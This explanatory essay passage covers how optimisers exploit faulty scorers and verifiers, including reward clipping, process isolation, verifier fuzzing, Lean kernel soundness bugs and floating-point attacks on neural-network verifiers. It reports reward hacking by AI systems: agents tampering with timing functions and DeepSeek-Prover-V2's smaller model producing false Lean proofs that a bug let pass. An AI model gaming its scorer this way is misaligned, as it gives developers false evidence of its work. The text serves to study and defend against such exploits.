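Reward clipping became well known as a way to train game-playing agents rather than as a protection against bugs. In 2013, DeepMind researchers trained neural networks to play seven Atari games, whose points differ greatly in scale. They replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and left zeros unchanged, so they could use the same training settings for all the games. Atari points are whole numbers, so this gives the same result as clipping to the range from −1 to 1.

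Clipping limits how much one faulty reward can distort training, but it doesn't change the reward's sign. If a bug rewards harmful text, as in OpenAI's GPT-2 run, the clipped reward is still positive and the model learns to write that text. Clipping also doesn't stop an exploit that gives a small reward at every step, because the total can keep growing.

Clipping also changes the objective. Suppose one strategy earns 100 points at once and another earns 10 points twice. The first is better by 100 to 20, but after clipping the second is better by 2 to 1. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost is worth at least 20 times as much as eating a dot, but after clipping the two are worth the same.

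The code for clipping can also contain a scoring bug. In Python, `max(-1, min(1, r))` and `min(1, max(-1, r))` give the same result for any ordinary reward r. If r is NaN, the value that represents an undefined result, the inner function returns its first argument, so the first expression gives the top reward of 1 and the second gives −1.

If valid rewards always lie between 0 and 1, a reward of 20 means the scorer is faulty. Clipping it to 1 hides the fault and still gives the candidate the highest valid reward. Rejecting the reward and stopping to inspect the scorer is better. Clipping is more useful when very large rewards can be genuine and the developer is willing to change the objective to keep training stable.

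### Keeping the result out of the candidate's reach

A correct score is useless if the candidate can change it. The harness can prevent this by running the candidate in a separate process with its own memory.

Lin and colleagues compile and run each kernel in its own process, with a 300-second time limit. If the process crashes, the harness discards it and starts another, so one kernel can't damage the test of the next. But this doesn't fully separate a kernel from its own test. The harness sends the reference output to the kernel's process, and some agents interfered with the timing functions.

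Reading the candidate's code can't fully replace separation. Some submissions to SOL-ExecBench contained machine code disguised as text, which they loaded while running. A person or a language model reading the source code couldn't tell what the machine code would do.

A stricter harness runs the candidate and the scorer in separate processes. The candidate receives only the input and returns its answer as plain numbers or text. The scorer runs under another user account, which alone can read the correct answers and write the result. The candidate then can't delete the answer file, as the GenProg variant did, or overwrite the scorer's functions. Converting the answer to plain data also stops a candidate from passing by returning an object coded to compare equal to everything. Pickle, Python's usual format for sending objects between programs, would be unsafe here because loading a pickled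 object can run code.

If starting a process took a tenth of a second, starting a new one for each of the five million landings in one of Feldt's runs would add almost six days. Starting one for each of the 200,000 programs would add less than six hours, but a program could then carry information from one landing to the next.

The scorer is harder to separate from the candidate in speed tests, because the timer has to measure the candidate while both run on the same hardware. Processes may also share files, network access or graphics memory unless the harness blocks or clears them. Even complete separation doesn't help if the scorer mishandles a valid-looking answer, such as a NaN sent as plain text.

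### Rescoring the best candidates

Some strict checks are too slow to run on every candidate. If a fast scorer takes a millisecond per candidate and a strict one takes a second, the strict scorer would need about 56 hours for 200,000 candidates, but less than two minutes for the best 100. The harness can therefore use the fast scorer during the search and the strict one on the top-scoring candidates.

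Recalculating a candidate's score at higher precision is a good first test. If the score changes noticeably, the original depended on rounding. With 30 digits, for example, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ correctly gives 1 instead of 0.

Rescoring works best at intervals during the search, because by the end all 100 top-scoring candidates may be copies of the same exploit, and the search may have long since lost the legitimate candidates. Even then, rescoring can't recover good candidates that the fast scorer wrongly rejected.

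Recalculating a score by a different method is a stronger test than recalculating it with more digits. When AlphaEvolve arranged thin triangles to cover as little area as possible, Georgiev and colleagues calculated the area with a geometry library, then rechecked it using sample points. If a bug in the library gave a false area, the second method would be unlikely to give the same one. But sampling is imprecise. With a million random points in a unit square and a true area of 0.1, the typical error is about 0.0003, so the check can't confirm an improvement smaller than that.

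The researchers also compared a direct count with a formula. They were looking for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, on a grid whose coordinates wrap around at a prime number p. For one three-dimensional construction, the formula for the number of points is p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8. When p is 5, this gives 53, which matches a direct count of the set they describe. In four dimensions they had no exact formula to compare with their counts, so they had to check the proof by hand.

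### Why two implementations can share an error

Agreement between two programs is convincing only if they are unlikely to fail in the same way. If both use the same faulty library, reference answer or compiler option, they can agree on a false score. Higher precision doesn't fix a flaw in a shared method. Two scorers that test −sin²(100πx) only at multiples of 0.01, where it equals zero, will both accept it however many digits they use.

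Programs can share errors even when different people write them. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent failures would predict. A faulty specification also produces shared errors. Two programs written to use straight lines between the points in AlphaEvolve's triangle-density problem would have computed the same impossible area.

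*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* suggests an alternative to verifying the full program. An unverified program would supply its answer with supporting evidence, called a certificate, and a simpler program would check both without repeating the whole calculation. The simpler program should be easier to get right, but it still has to check the correct property.

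Suppose a robot is stuck in a room and can never reach its goal. At every step it stays where it is, so its chance of success, x, is the same now as one step later, which gives the equation x = x. The correct answer is 0, but 1 also satisfies the equation, so a checker that tests only the equation would accept a claim that the robot is certain to succeed. The checker must also confirm that x is the smallest solution.

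## Testing and proving that a scorer is correct

Programmers usually check a scorer by running it on candidates whose true quality they already know. A long series of passed tests is good evidence that ordinary software is correct, but it is weaker evidence for a scorer, because an optimiser will later run the scorer on far more candidates and favour any that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

### What a clean test establishes

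Suppose a programmer picks 10,000 wrong candidates at random and the scorer rejects them all. If the scorer accepts a wrong candidate with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the programmer can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. In general, n tests with no false positives give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

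| Clean random tests | Upper bound on the rate | False positives this allows in 200,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 6,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 60 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | About 1 |

Even these figures assume that the optimiser picks candidates the same way the programmer picks test inputs. Suppose a scorer gives a false positive on just one of the 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit input. The chance that 10,000 random tests include that value is about 1 in 430,000. But an optimiser can reach it step by step if neighbouring values also score slightly too high. Most of its candidates may then be false positives, even though the false-positive rate among random inputs is still almost zero.

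### Fuzzing verifiers before training

In June 2026, Ray used fuzzing, which means testing with unusual inputs, on verifiers like those used to train language models. He wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for three tasks, with a strict version of each for comparison.

The faulty verifier for mathematics took the first number in a reply as the answer. For tool calls, which are structured requests to another program (for example, to send an email), the faulty verifier checked only that the required fields were present. For code, it ran only the tests visible to the model and also accepted a program that printed the expected text without calculating anything.

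Ray's fuzzer then generated cases that targeted these faults, such as a reply that mentions the right number but ends with a different answer. He ran both versions on the same cases, in ten runs with different random seeds.

| Task | Wrong cases per run | Faulty verifier accepts | Strict verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 83% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 87% | 0% |
| Code | 100 | 56% | 0% |

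The rates are high because the cases closely matched the planted faults, so they are not estimates for verifiers in real use. The ablations, in which Ray added the strict checks one at a time, are more useful.

| Task | Wrong cases still accepted after each step |
|---|---|
| Mathematics (120) | First number 100, marked final answer 28, no contradictory answers 28, tight tolerance 0 |
| Tool calls (500) | Required fields 437, tool name 374, field values 187, no extra fields 124, no duplicate fields 62, nothing around the request 0 |
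| Code (100) | Printed text allowed 55, return value required 26, hidden tests 0 |

A tool-call verifier with every check except the last still accepted 12% of the wrong cases. The check for contradictory answers removed nothing, but it might have removed some wrong cases if Ray had added it before the rule about marked answers. The order of the checks therefore affects how useful each one appears.

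Ray also tried three existing open-source verifiers. On 100 mathematics cases, math-verify accepted all 40 correct ones and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those ten mentioned the right value in passing but did not mark it as the final answer. Ray reasonably calls this a mismatch with his own stricter rule, since another developer might want to accept such replies. A verifier built on the algebra library SymPy accepted all 40 correct cases and none of the wrong ones, but it could read only 76 of the 100 cases, compared with 90 for math-verify.

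Ray warns that a verifier can achieve a low false positive rate by handling fewer formats. In this test the narrower verifier also accepted all 40 correct cases, but it might reject correct answers in formats the test did not include. The third verifier, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty tool calls only because it couldn't parse any of them, so this result is no evidence that it can detect a bad request.

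To see how quickly a search could find an exploit, Ray ran 100 trials each for mathematics and tool calls. The search had access only to the rewards, and it chose replies from a fixed pool of templates. It found an exploit within two queries in 94 mathematics trials and 98 tool-call trials, and within four queries in every trial. However, two random choices would succeed 94% of the time if about three-quarters of the templates were exploits, so we can learn little from this result about rare faults.

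Ray cautions that the strict verifiers' error rate of zero holds only for the cases he generated. Even if the 120 wrong mathematics cases in a run had been a random sample, zero errors would still leave an upper bound of about 2.5% on the error rate. He also designed the faults, cases and repairs together, so the strict versions had an easier test than a real model would give them.

### Optimisers as testers

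Developers can also use an optimiser to search for scoring bugs. Feldt's 2002 workbench evolved tests instead of programs. It favoured tests that made the software behave in new ways, and the developer judged whether that behaviour was right. Mark Harman and Bryan Jones named the wider field search-based software engineering in 2001.

The tester needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure. For an aircraft-braking simulator, the search could maximise the difference between the recorded force and the same force calculated with Python's integers, which can't overflow. If the calculation uses only whole numbers, any difference means that an overflow occurred.

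In 2015, Daming Zou and colleagues used a genetic algorithm in this way to find inputs that cause large floating-point errors, and tested it on 154 functions. A simple formula shows why a search can beat random testing. For small x, the value of (1 − cos x)/x² is very close to 0.5, but double precision gives:

| x | Computed value |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.499999997 |
| 0.000001 | 0.50004 |
| 0.00000001 | 0 |

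A random x between 0 and 1 has about a one in 100 million chance of being small enough to give 0. But the error generally grows as x shrinks, so a search that repeatedly divides x by ten reaches a value that small in eight steps.

This kind of search requires a more reliable calculation to check the scorer against. Higher precision can provide one for a formula, but there is no such calculation for a scorer that judges a robot's behaviour. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 robot verifiers and found three ways of validating them. Researchers compare the verifier with a fixed reference such as human labels, measure how well a robot performs after training on the verifier's scores, or search for inputs that the verifier scores wrongly.

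Like passing any test on a fixed set, agreement with human labels doesn't rule out errors on cases outside the set. Training a robot with the verifier is a harder test, but a good result may only mean that the run never found the fault. Searching for wrong scores is the most direct test, although confirming a suspected error may require a run on a physical robot. Wan and colleagues observe that verifiers whose judgments are frequent and easy to obtain tend to be less trustworthy.

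A developer can test a verifier under optimisation by running the optimiser for longer and longer, and having a person check a random sample of the accepted candidates each time. If the share of correct ones falls as the search continues, the optimiser is probably exploiting the verifier. In one of Ray's experiments, a simple search against the faulty mathematics verifier reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of its replies. Searching against the strict verifier instead gave a reward of 0.76, so a developer who compared only the rewards would have preferred the faulty verifier.

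### What a proof of no overflow covers

A test covers one input at a time, whereas a formal proof can cover every input that meets stated conditions. For example, if the braking simulator accepts only pressures from 0 to 20,000, the earlier calculation shows that no force can exceed 1,000,000. The forces from 25 landings add up to at most 25,000,000, which fits in a signed 32-bit integer, so the total can't overflow either, whatever the candidate does.

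Software can do this kind of reasoning on large programs. In 2003, the French analyser Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 had none of the kinds of run-time errors that Astrée checks for, including overflow.

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, if some computable functions have the property and others lack it. For example, no tool can tell, for every possible scorer, whether it ever returns 1.

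A similar argument shows that no analyser can always tell whether a program overflows. Given any program P, a programmer could write another that simulates P without overflowing and then, if P finishes, adds 1 to the largest 32-bit integer. The new program overflows only if P finishes, so an analyser that could always detect overflow could also be used to tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every P.

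Neither result rules out proving that a particular scorer is correct. An analyser can also avoid the problem by returning "unknown" whenever it can't prove a program safe, so that it never labels a faulty program "safe". Developers write their own scorers, so they can keep the code simple enough for the analyser to succeed, for instance by giving every loop a fixed limit.

### Proving the wrong statement

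A scorer can be free of overflow and still be wrong, for example by giving every candidate full marks. To rule out such a scorer, the developer has to prove something about the task itself, which requires an exact description of the task.

Mathematicians use the programming language Lean to write theorems and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks each proof. Developers also use Lean to score language models, because a proof that passes should be correct. But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean, and that statement may be a poor translation of the original problem.

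Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, checked about 10,000 problems from five Lean benchmarks and their variants. Their tools gave 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with mechanical confirmation of a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. These totals count some problems more than once because the variants overlap.

Lean's arithmetic causes some of these defects. Subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 gives 0. The statement "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is therefore false for Lean's natural numbers, though it is true in ordinary arithmetic. Division by zero also gives 0 instead of an error.

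A bad translation can make a problem impossible or too easy. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two models 20 problems with confirmed defects, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. The AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős with a trivial proof, but the translated version was weaker than the one he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation before then.

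A proof covers only part of a working program, even when the statement it proves is correct. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* tested lean-zip, a data compression library that ten AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct. The tests found two bugs. According to a passage quoted on Hacker News, one let an attacker disable the program, which none of the proved statements ruled out. The other was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the proofs assume is correct.

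### Neural networks verified in exact arithmetic

A proof can also assume arithmetic that the computer doesn't perform. Verifiers for image classifiers try to prove that no small change to an image can alter its label. Many use exact real numbers to model the network's arithmetic, although the computer rounds the results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows how to exploit this difference in a verifier called MIPVerify.

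They first darkened an image until it only just passed the verifier's safety check. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a mistake. Finally, they made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and kept those that brought the network closer still. If rounding made the network choose the wrong label, they had a counterexample to the verifier's result.

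Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from each of two collections on five implementations of the arithmetic, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. They succeeded in 32 of 64 cases on an implementation that trades accuracy for speed, and in 8 of 64 on the most resistant one. They chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify classified as safe, so these rates do not show how often it is wrong about ordinary images.

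Jia and Rinard reject fixed safety margins, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming safety only up to 0.09999, because someone who designs the network can make the rounding error larger than any fixed margin. Their results with another verifier, CROWN, give margins some support, since CROWN overestimates the effect of each change and certified none of the darkened digits. But CROWN did certify a network that they built specially to mislead it, even though rounding could make that network give wrong answers. A margin can therefore protect against accidental errors, but not against a search that controls the network's design.

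In 2021, Zsombor Zombori and colleagues reported that they had also fooled MIPVerify with a specially built network. As a defence, they proposed making small random changes to the network's parameters. In 2025, Attila Szász and colleagues misled even verifiers that allow for their own rounding. Their networks detected the order and precision of the calculations on the machine that ran them, and behaved differently from what the verifier had proved. Jia and Rinard had warned that such proofs hold only for particular implementations, and suggested restricting networks to values so coarse that rounding errors can't change the result.

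### The Lean bug and DeepSeek-Prover-V2

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) trained two language models to write Lean proofs, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 671 billion. A proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. The larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Unexpectedly, the smaller model solved 13 that the larger one had not, which brought their combined total to 62.

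The smaller model often used Lean functions for cardinal numbers, which describe the sizes of sets, and the larger model did not. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning, but at least some of the apparent skill was a way to keep Lean from reporting an error.

A Lean user can mark a missing part of a proof with the word `sorry`, and Lean warns that the proof is incomplete. The command `apply?` searches Lean's library for useful results, but it means the same as `sorry` if it remains in the finished proof (*LeanTree*, 2025). In the version of Lean that Ren and colleagues used, a mismatch between levels in Lean's hierarchy of types could suppress the warning. Jason Rute wrote on Lean Zulip (2025), the community's discussion forum, that one of the cardinal-number functions raises the type level and so triggers the bug.

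Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify at least three affected proofs, two of them PutnamBench solutions by the smaller model. This confirms that the model produced false proofs that Lean appeared to accept, but does not show that all 13 extra solutions were false. LeanTree suggests that the smaller model may have learned the exploit during training. This is plausible because the model's reward came from the same software, but proving it would require comparing the model before and after training. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), the second version of the DeepSeek paper corrected the results.

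Kim Morrison argued on Lean Zulip that this was a fault in the user interface, not in Lean's logic, because nobody could use such a false proof to prove anything else. That distinction matters to mathematicians who build on earlier theorems, but it didn't affect the reward, because the harness counted the missing error message as success.

The model could still exploit the bug in a later experiment. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes another of the model's proofs that compiled and passed a scan for the word `sorry`. The proof ran two legitimate commands and used `apply?` when they failed. The researchers exposed it by having Lean list every assumption the proof depended on. The list included the assumption that stands for an unfinished step. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend running this check and using an up-to-date version of Lean for both training and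 evaluation.

### Does repeated patching converge?

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. According to an account that the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof passed two separately written checkers by exploiting a missing check in Lean's kernel and an unrelated bug in an older version of nanoda, an independent checker. Lean's developers prepared a fix within an hour of receiving the bug report.

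Lean (2026) lists several later kernel bugs in its notes for an August release, including some that OpenAI's internal models had helped to find. Each bug made it possible to prove a false statement, and from that any other statement can be proved.

| Fault in Lean's official kernel | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Missing check on nested types | An older version accepted the false Collatz disproof |
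| Stored comparisons made later results depend on their order | Rejects the false proofs |
| Wrong test for whether an expression is a proposition | Accepted the false proof |
| Overflow of a 32-bit counter | Not affected |

The last fault was numerical overflow in the proof checker. Lean counts the references to each object in memory and reuses the object's memory when no references remain. If the counter overflows, Lean can reuse memory that the checker still needs. An attack required about 18 gigabytes of free memory, probably because overflowing a signed 32-bit counter takes about 2.1 billion references, which fill 17 gigabytes at 8 bytes each.

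Some people expect this process to produce a sound checker. The kernel is small and implements a precise mathematical theory, so developers can tell exactly when it is wrong. According to a Lean presentation, comparing independent kernels exposes bugs that no single kernel would reveal. The Collatz disproof needed a different bug in each checker, so comparing them makes an attack harder. The developers also maintain a shared test suite and ask contributors for more cases that a checker must reject. Some repairs go beyond the reported fault. For example, the kernel now checks all the rules it generates for a new data type, including those that no known attack has used.

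The opposing view is that each patch covers only faults that someone has already found. The August notes support this view too, because developers corrected the test for propositions and then found a copy of the old code in another file. The same fault also showed that independent checkers can share a mistake. After the Collatz case, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said, "This is going to keep happening", according to Openwall (2026). A month later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a fault in its text-handling code, outside the kernel.

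The number of bugs found can't settle the dispute, because searches also became more powerful in 2026. A better measure is how often separate searches find the same bugs. If one search finds ten bugs, another finds eight, and four appear in both, a standard estimate is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 bugs in total. Together the searches have found 14, which leaves about six. The estimate is probably too low, because both searches are likely to find the easy bugs and miss the hard ones.

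The case that repeated bug fixes will eventually make a scorer correct is strongest for a small program with an exact specification, such as Lean's kernel. It is much weaker for a simulator or a program that grades written answers, because nobody has listed everything the code should reject. For example, when physicists patched their carbon model to rule out one impossible arrangement, the optimiser found another.

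People also disagree about how long a false Lean proof could go unnoticed. Reviewers could see that the Collatz disproof was a cheat. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* includes a bet that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems.
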